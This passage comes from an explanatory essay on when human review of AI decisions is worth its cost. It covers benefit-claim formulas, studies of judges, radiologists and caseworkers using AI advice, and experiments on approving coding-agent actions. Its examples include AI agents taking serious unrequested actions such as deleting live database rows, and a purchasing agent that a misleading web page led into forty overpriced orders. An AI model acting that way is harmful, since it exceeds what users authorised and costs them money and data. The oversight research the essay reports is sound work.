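| 2% | $5,000 | $60.00 | $39.20 | $10.00 | +$10.80 |
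| 0.5% | $5,000 | $15.00 | $39.80 | $10.00 | −$34.80 |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $150.00 | $39.80 | $10.00 | +$100.20 |

As a system makes fewer errors, its reviewers need to be more accurate, because they have fewer errors to catch but just as many chances to spoil a correct decision. At a 0.5% error rate, about 87% of the reviewer's changes are wrong. Even if she caught every error, review would lose $24.80 a claim. She would have to cut her false override rate from 2% to about 0.25% for review to break even at her current 60% catch rate.

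The catch rate may also fall when reviewers expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment where AI reviewers checked drafts written by another AI. When 30% of the drafts contained errors but the reviewers were told 3%, they looked up less and let more errors through. The experiment didn't test people, but a caseworker who has seen two hundred correct claims in a row may well start to skim.

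The more harm each error causes, the lower the error rate at which review is worth its cost. If each error causes $5,000 of harm, review is worth its cost when the system gets more than about 1.6% of claims wrong. At $50,000 per error, that threshold falls to about 0.17%.

The estimate counts irreversibility as part of the harm of an error, with no separate term for it. Wrongly refusing a claim does far more harm if it leads to eviction than if a tribunal soon overturns the refusal. Quick and accessible appeals therefore reduce the value of reviewing claims in advance, but only for harm that an appeal can still repair.

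### Getting the numbers

The agency can estimate the system's error rate by having experienced staff rework a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers. American states already do something similar for SNAP, the food assistance program, where human caseworkers make most of the decisions. Each month, auditors draw a random sample of households, review their files, re-interview the recipients and work out what each household should have received. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses the results of these audits to simulate different ways of checking cases before payment.

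The sample must be large. If the agency reworks 400 claims and finds eight errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. In the example, review is worth its cost only if the rate is above about 1.6%, so this sample can't show whether it is. Estimating a 2% rate to within 0.3 percentage points takes roughly 8,400 claims. Even at an hour each, reworking them takes no more staff time than five weeks of checking every claim for ten minutes.

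To estimate the other two rates, the agency has to record what its reviewers do and check whether they were right. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends separating four outcomes: a machine error the reviewer corrects, a machine error she accepts, a correct output she needlessly changes, and an ambiguous case she passes on. The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of how well reviewers perform. In the first example, the caseworkers make 316 changes a week, but 196 of those changes are wrong.

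Measuring the catch rate this way is slow, because a thousand reworked claims contain only about 20 AI errors. The agency could instead plant known errors among the claims, as long as it removes them before anyone is paid or refused. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The harm figure is an average, and the harm can vary widely from one error to another. An average of $5,000 might mean that nine errors in ten cost $1,000 and the tenth leads to an eviction that costs $41,000. Multiplying this average by the catch rate assumes that caseworkers catch both kinds equally well. If they still catch 60% of errors overall but only 30% of those that end in eviction, review prevents $36 of harm per claim instead of $60, and the gain of $10.80 becomes a loss of $13.20. The agency should therefore calculate the gain or loss separately for each serious kind of error.

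People will disagree about what an eviction costs, but they may find it easier to agree on whether an error costs more than the break-even figure, which is $4,100 in the first example. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same reasoning to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4, an early language model. Consultants without GPT-4 were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Consultants with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Using the model was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work, and few clients would consider the harm that small.

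The cost of review is the easiest term to estimate. Chohlas-Wood assumes $40 an hour for wages and benefits, so a ten-minute check costs about $6.70. Supervision and delay could account for the rest of the $10. Delay matters most in emergencies, where waiting for a doctor to confirm a recommendation could do more harm than the errors she would catch (Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025).

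An office can't just borrow these rates from elsewhere. Sheridan later warned that comparing people with machines requires "data that are context dependent, but these data are mostly unavailable" (quoted in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation*, 2003). An office without its own data can still run the calculation with optimistic and pessimistic values. If review is worthwhile under both, the office doesn't need more precise measurements. If the result depends on the value chosen for a particular rate, the office knows to measure that rate first.

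### Reviewing only some decisions

Reviewing some claims may be worth the cost even when reviewing all of them loses money. Suppose the improved system, which gets 50 claims in 10,000 wrong, can pick out the 1,000 claims where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. Their error rate is 4%, so reviewing them gains an average of $71.60 per claim. Caseworkers would catch 24 of the 40 errors each week. Reviewing the other 9,000 claims would catch only six more, cost $90,000 and lead to about 180 wrong overrides.

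If a claim has probability *p* of being wrong, reviewing it prevents an average of *p* × 0.60 × $5,000 in harm. The review costs $10, plus an average of (1 − *p*) × 0.02 × $2,000 from wrong overrides. The benefit equals the cost when 3,000*p* = 50 − 40*p*, or *p* = 1.64%. The agency should therefore send a claim to a caseworker if its probability of being wrong is above 1.64%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a simpler rule for reviewers who never make mistakes, which is to review a decision whenever the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. Here that threshold is $10 / $5,000, or 0.2%. Allowing for the caseworkers' mistakes raises it about eightfold, so an agency that assumed perfect reviewers would send them far too many claims.

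The threshold also depends on how much harm an error would cause. If the applicant is facing eviction and an error would cost $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.17%. That claim might go to a caseworker even though the chance of error is low, while the system automatically pays an ordinary claim with the same chance of error.

Computer scientists study such rules under the name "learning to defer". In an influential formulation, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the system is trained to choose, for each case, whether predicting or handing the case to an expert has the lower cost. The cost of using the expert can also vary by case, so the system can learn to keep a hard case if the expert is more likely than the system to get it wrong.

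Yu and colleagues tested several rules on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm three times as much. If the expert is always right, she should review a prediction of a safe day when its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a prediction of a warm day only when its chance of error exceeds 33%. Under their formula, if she is right just 90% of the time, she should never review a prediction of a warm day, because she might wrongly declare the day safe.

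The more elaborate methods were not reliably better. A model trained on six kinds of warning sign ranked likely errors slightly better than the system's own confidence did. But a simple rule that sent the least confident predictions to the expert cost the equivalent of 0.416 reviews a day, against 0.567 for the trained model. Another rule sent 93% of the errors to review, but it did so by sending three-quarters of all days, and it cost about twice as much as a fully automatic policy tuned to the same costs. The share of errors a rule sends to people is therefore a poor basis for judging it. The costs were illustrative and the task covered a single river, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to other systems.

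A threshold works only if the probabilities are roughly right. When a system is confident and wrong, the claim never reaches a caseworker, and nobody finds out. The agency therefore has to audit a random sample of the claims it doesn't review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts such audits as part of the human workload. Yu and colleagues also added a check for inputs unlike those the model had learned from. When they applied the model at ten other river stations, the check flagged every case. Reviewing every case is safe, but it was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations only if reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number.

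Chohlas-Wood's simulation suggests that the information a reviewer receives can matter as much as which cases she gets. A risk model can rank SNAP cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to search the file for it. An AI tool could instead point to a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.

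In 27 jurisdictions, error rates were high enough to trigger new federal penalties. Flags alone brought 19 of them below the limit, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Part of the combination's cost advantage follows directly from the assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that AI can reliably flag these errors in real files. Flags also can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned.

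The number of reviewers limits all these schemes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) handles this with two cut-offs. The system accepts cases above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. The designer sets the cut-offs so that the cases sent to people fit the review budget. If they exceed it, a queue forms, and the cost of sending one more case then depends on how many are already waiting (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026).

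Reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who pays less attention as requests pile up, and finds that sending her every request can be less safe than sending her fewer. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it suggests that the agency should measure the catch rate at the workload it plans to impose.

### What the formula leaves out

The catch rate accounts for mistakes that the system and the reviewer share only if the agency measures it on the system's real errors. A caseworker who decides 95% of claims correctly by herself won't necessarily catch 95% of the system's mistakes. She may catch almost none of those that come from a tax record they both rely on. Planted errors won't reveal this problem, because whoever plants them has to know what an error looks like. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats the person and the machine as watching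 partly correlated signals, and concludes that the machine's best setting when it works alone is not the best setting for the pair.

The formula also treats each decision as separate. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an AI purchasing agent that reads a misleading web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. In their simple model, errors spread through later unreviewed actions, so some review can be worthwhile even when the harm from an average action is less than the cost of checking it. In one example, where that harm is 80% of the review cost, they conclude that people should check about 92% of actions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how fast errors spread in practice, and their model assumes that reviewers catch every error. Stopping the system early could limit the same damage,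 perhaps with far fewer reviews.

The value of review is harder to estimate when errors are rare but catastrophic. Suppose one kind of error would do a billion dollars of harm. If it happens once in a million decisions, it adds $1,000 to the expected harm of each decision, and a $10 review that catches even a tenth of such errors prevents $100 of expected harm. If it happens once in ten billion decisions, it adds only ten cents. The agency can't tell from its records which rate is correct. Even 300 decisions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million decisions without a failure.

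Putting a guess into the formula makes the answer look more exact than it is. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and one option is to choose the arrangement with the least bad worst case. Taken literally, this would justify almost any amount of review because it ignores probability. Kandikatla and Radeljić instead match the form of oversight to a broad level of risk, with a person in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low ones. This is cruder than a calculation but doesn't require a probability that nobody knows. The reviewer might still be unable to recognise the catastrophe coming, in which case limiting what the system can do is better protection.

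The formula counts harm regardless of who suffers it. An agency that counts only its own expenses might value a wrong refusal at $500, the cost of handling the appeal. The errors caught are then worth $6 a claim, and review never seems worth its cost, because the estimate leaves out the harm to applicants, who bear most of it. The SNAP penalties push states in a similar direction because they depend on the dollars that states overpay or underpay. Chohlas-Wood notes that his simulations don't establish whether the tools would reduce wrongful denials. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention on actions that affect people other than the one who delegated the task, among other things.

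Even an accurate total doesn't show whether errors fall unfairly on one group. If the system is right for nearly everyone else but wrong for 8% of self-employed applicants, review may not appear worth its cost on average, even though self-employed people keep wrongly losing their housing benefit. Darapaneni and colleagues, following the philosopher John Rawls, suggest also judging a system by its effect on the people worst off under it. The agency can at least run the formula separately for each group. In the example, an 8% error rate would make review worth about $193 a claim for the self-employed.

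Some reasons for requiring a human decision, such as the applicant's dignity, aren't costs and can't be given a dollar value. A law may also require a person to decide regardless of what the calculation shows, and Darapaneni and colleagues treat such rules as fixed limits within which an organisation minimises its costs. The formula is still useful because it shows how much the requirement costs. Reviewing every claim from the improved system would cost $34.80 a claim, or $348,000 a week, for a benefit other than fewer errors. Legislators may think the requirement is worth that cost, but they should know that most of it is harm to applicants whose correct decisions a caseworker changed.

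## Testing whether experts correct the AI's mistakes

Researchers have studied judges, doctors and caseworkers who decide with AI advice, both in experiments and at work. Some corrected a good share of the AI's errors, but many would have done better to accept its answer. An office that has never measured its experts' catch rate and false override rate may wrongly assume that they do well on both.

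### The pair against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread of results within them. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

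People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. If only measured performance mattered, it would have been better on average to use only the stronger of the two.

That average doesn't show how often the pair won, and the results varied widely, depending largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI, by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI on it.

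The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when granting or refusing a claim, the pair did worse by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, though this could be chance because there were only 34 results. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

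Many of the participants were students or online workers doing short tasks, so the figures don't transfer directly to a benefits office. AI systems have also improved a lot since mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, there are now more tasks where the AI is better than the person and adding a person makes the result worse.

### Judges with risk scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of advice to a judge. At a first hearing, the judge either released the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demanded cash bail. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to rate the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a formula turned the ratings into a recommendation. The judge saw this recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

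*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and in 24.5% when the judge could. The advice had some influence, but the share of people who had to post cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%. The judge's error rate didn't change either. An error here means demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releasing someone who then misbehaved.

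The judge was mostly right to resist the tool's recommendations. Always following them would have produced more errors on missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, largely because the tool recommended cash bail too often. A large language model in the judge's place would also have done worse than the judge.

A single judge held all the hearings, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), so the trial is weak evidence about judges in general, though it is good evidence about that judge. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues published their results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

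*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied many bail judges and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrode it no better than at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. The study did not randomise the advice, so its results depend on statistical estimates of how detained people would have behaved if released. The results also come from one American city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

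The Dane County judge may resemble the best 10%, or the Wisconsin tool may have been easier to beat. In *Man and Machine*, a more recent review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) concluded that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Radiologists with a second opinion

Researchers studying bail decisions struggle to establish who was right. This is easier in radiology, because researchers can give many doctors the same image and compare their answers with those of leading specialists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimate of the probability of disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both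 added. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers treated the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, so most of them could have improved by copying it. Seeing its estimates moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history brought their answers about 4% closer to the standard.

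Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of disease, and worse when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range. Their assessments improved with the AI if they had been unsure on their own, but got worse if they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a miss is extremely costly, a radiologist should take part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those she should not see the AI's answer.

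This result comes from a single algorithm published in 2019, and the specialists who set the standard can be wrong. More importantly, the AI couldn't read the clinical history. Radiologists would have less to add to a newer system that reads both the images and the history, though they might also make better use of its advice if it came in a different form. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI.

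*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used hospital records to follow 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year of using it, but only 12% by the second year. Individuals still differed widely, and some kept rejecting about half of the flags.

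The fall could mean that the radiologists learned how reliable the AI was, or that they stopped checking it carefully. The study doesn't show which, because it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Mortality stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring. Follow-up scans are hard to interpret too. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis might have been wrong, or treatment might have worked.

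Doctors also leave many of their own mistakes uncorrected when an AI offers a better answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it 35.4% to 47.2% of the time after getting AI help, depending on the physician. For the senior physicians, these corrections outnumbered the cases where the AI misled them. This is encouraging for AI as an adviser, but a hospital that wants doctors to check an AI needs to know how often they correct the AI when it is wrong.

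### Caseworkers with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a test of whether experts correct an AI's mistakes. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the tool had been using some wrong inputs, for example by counting past records as zero.

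De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used 11,802 reports to compare the score the workers saw with the one they should have seen. The workers investigated 66% of all the cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. So they were somewhat more likely to override the marking when it was wrong, but they still investigated most of the cases marked by mistake.

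They did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those the tool had underrated, compared with about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the underrated families they visited went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high, except in the top band.

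De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. The workers still had the call itself and the original records, which didn't contain the fault, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired afterwards might not know what to look for.

The study is encouraging but has limits. Most of the errors were small, and even the corrected score is only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. The errors weren't randomly assigned, so the families they affected may have differed from the rest. The data end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the tool was introduced. If hotline workers behave like the radiologists in the hospital study, they may have become more deferential to the tool later.

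### Breast screening with AI as the dispatcher

In these studies, a person decided whether to accept the AI's answer. The Swedish MASAI trial instead used AI mainly to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Under standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also use the AI to help them find suspicious areas.

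*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

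The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is the gap between these two rates, but it isn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening raised the rate by more than 20%, and it showed that it didn't. AI-supported screening also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

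The trial is good evidence that an AI can decide which mammograms are worth a second reading, at least when the first reader is a specialist. It doesn't show that AI can screen women by itself, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It also shows that AI help can be useful, though on average it wasn't in Agarwal's experiment. The difference may be that a radiologist can look at a suspicious area the AI marks and judge it for herself, but she can't check a bare probability. The trial tested the scores and the detection aid together, however, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

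### Why reviewers miss errors and add new ones

A reviewer is most useful when she has information the system lacks. A caseworker can phone an applicant and learn that the "income" on a bank statement was a loan from his sister. If she sees only what the system used, she can still correct its mistakes by reasoning better, but that gets harder as systems improve.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, can keep experts from using this information. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two forms. In an omission error, a caseworker overlooks a problem because the system raised no warning. In a commission error, she refuses a claim because the system recommended refusal, although a payslip in the file shows that the applicant qualifies. Earlier research links the bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and finds less of it among people who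 have to answer for their decisions. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are.

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgments. A caseworker who sees a proposed award of $600 may start from that number and adjust it too little. Deciding before she sees the system's answer could prevent this, but she may then anchor on her own. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. The physicians in the 2026 diagnosis study did about as well, and sometimes better, when they used the AI while reasoning rather than afterwards. So the best order isn't obvious, and it may differ between offices.

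Agarwal and colleagues put numbers on how people combine the two answers. They work with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In their model, with small errors left out:

> log(final odds) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave far too little weight to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. By itself, automation neglect would only make the AI less helpful, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction is no worse off.

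The harm came from a second mistake, which was that the radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects one patient in ten. A radiologist sees a shadow and thinks the chance of disease is 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual 10%, the AI's estimate seems to be further evidence of disease. If she treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight, it multiplies her odds by 3.9. Even with a weight of 0.26, it raises her estimate from 50% to about 59%. But if the AI's estimate is above 10% only because of the same shadow, it adds no new evidence of disease. It may even be a reason to lower her estimate, since the AI's estimate based on that shadow is lower than hers.

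In 22.5% of the readings, the AI's estimate supported one conclusion by itself but the opposite one after the researchers accounted for what the radiologist had already seen. Radiologists were less accurate on these readings when they saw the AI's estimate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly shows in theory that AI help can make decisions worse when people count overlapping information twice.

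Some overrides are random. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer reverses 100 of the 1,000 at random, she will on average fix five errors and create 95.

People may also follow a recommendation because departing from it is risky for them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks this is consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for judges. If a released person commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation only if it supported release. If reviewers follow recommendations for this reason, teaching them more about the system's accuracy won't change much.

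### When to expect reviewers to help

Reviewers are most likely to help on the kinds of cases where they are at least as accurate as the system, even if they are less accurate overall.

It also helps if a reviewer has a source that the system didn't use, as the hotline workers did, and enough time to consult it.

A reviewer must also know when to trust her own judgment over the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more from AI. Neither years of practice nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. An agency therefore has to test reviewers and can't rely on seniority to pick good ones.

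### A pilot

The benefits agency can run such a test on old claims, so that no applicant suffers from its mistakes.

1. Assemble 1,000 past claims, including 100 that the system got wrong. Two experienced officials establish the right answer to each without seeing the system's, and a third settles any disagreement.
2. Ask caseworkers to decide each claim by themselves, with the files and phone notes they would normally have, and record how sure they are.
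3. Show them the system's answer and record their final decision, with a reason if they depart from either answer.
4. Compare the caseworker's first answer, the system's answer and the final decision with the right one.

If the agency plans to show caseworkers the system's answer from the start, it should also test them that way on a separate, randomly chosen set of claims. Writing down their own answer first may change how caseworkers use the system's answer, so without this comparison the agency would be testing only a procedure it doesn't plan to adopt. Agarwal and colleagues faced a similar problem, so in one version of their experiment the same radiologists read each X-ray with and without AI, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget it.

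Suppose the results of the main test look like this:

| | System wrong (100 claims) | System right (900 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right before seeing the system's answer | 60 | 800 |
| Caseworker right in the final decision | 45 | 880 |

The catch rate is 45%, and the false override rate is 20 in 900, or 2.2%. The first row helps explain these rates. Before seeing the system's answers, caseworkers were right about 60 of the 100 claims it got wrong. They finished with only 45 right, so they gave up at least 15 correct answers after seeing a wrong one. That points to automation bias or anchoring, which a better review procedure might reduce. If they had started with only ten right, a better procedure would hardly help. They would need better information, or the agency would need a different form of control.

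The final decisions contain 75 errors, compared with 100 for the system alone and 140 for the caseworkers alone. But the pilot deliberately included many claims that the system got wrong, so this result doesn't show that review will reduce errors in practice. If the system gets only 2% of ordinary claims wrong, then at the same two rates caseworkers would correct 90 errors in every 10,000 claims and add about 218. With the harm and cost figures from the earlier example, review would lose almost $9 a claim.

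The catch rate may also be lower in practice, where errors are rarer than in the pilot. With 100 wrong claims, the measured catch rate is accurate only to within about ten percentage points. That is enough to tell a good arrangement from a very poor one, but five errors per caseworker are far too few to rank 20 caseworkers.

A court can't establish the right answers this way, because it never learns whether people who had to post cash bail would have returned without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues address it by randomising whether judges see the AI's advice in each case, then comparing the cases with advice to those without.

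Suppose a judge sees 2,000 cases, randomly assigned so that 1,000 come with advice and 1,000 without. Without advice, she releases 750 people, of whom 150 miss court and 600 return. With advice, she releases 740, of whom 130 miss court and 610 return. Let *G* be the number in each 1,000 who would return if released. Nobody knows *G*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Her errors without advice are the 150 people who missed court plus the *G* − 600 who would have returned but had to post cash bail, or *G* − 450 in total. With advice, they are 130 + (*G* − 610), or *G* − 480. The advice therefore prevented about 30 errors per 1,000 cases, whatever *G* is. The method requires that the advice affect people only through the judge's decision, so she shouldn't tell them what it was.

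A pilot tests reviewers while they are new to a system. In the pulmonary embolism study, the rejection rate had more than halved by the second year. The agency should therefore repeat the test after a year of use and whenever the supplier changes the system.

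## Choosing which actions of an AI agent need approval

A caseworker reviewing claims makes one decision per applicant, but an AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and any of them could need approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

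Most actions an AI agent takes are harmless, such as opening a file or running a test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model classified the actions, so the figure is rough.

The reviewer is usually the user who set the task. She wants the task finished and has no time set aside for checking the agent's work. In the Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If the agent asks for approval before every action, most of its requests will be about details the user meant to leave to the agent.

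### The planted command

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on most individual and team plans. The check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change, mainly with an experiment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which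 gives the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Having the testers review those commands after the check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A user who sees one prompt a day might read it more carefully than these testers did, but the experiment didn't test that.

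Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate didn't change. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, since they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. People working on their own systems would probably block more. Anthropic also built the check it was testing and benefits commercially if its agent can run longer without stopping. Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment gives no false override rate for the testers or the check. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested an earlier version of the check on deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that it missed far more.

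In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on.

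### Prompts and plans in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate could reflect careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. But when Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. A user who rejects a plan has probably read it and formed an opinion, even if she just wants a different design and hasn't seen a danger. A click on "approve" is weaker evidence that she read the request.

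Constant prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

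Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

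This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in. Someone working on a live database might keep manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on what the monitoring flags. If it flags more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode will look safer.

### Fewer and plainer prompts

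People blocked much more in a study with fewer and simpler prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

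That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in everyday language, and an unwanted lounge pass is easier to recognise than a dangerous command. Some participants may also have been happy to buy $12 of travel insurance that the task didn't call for, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

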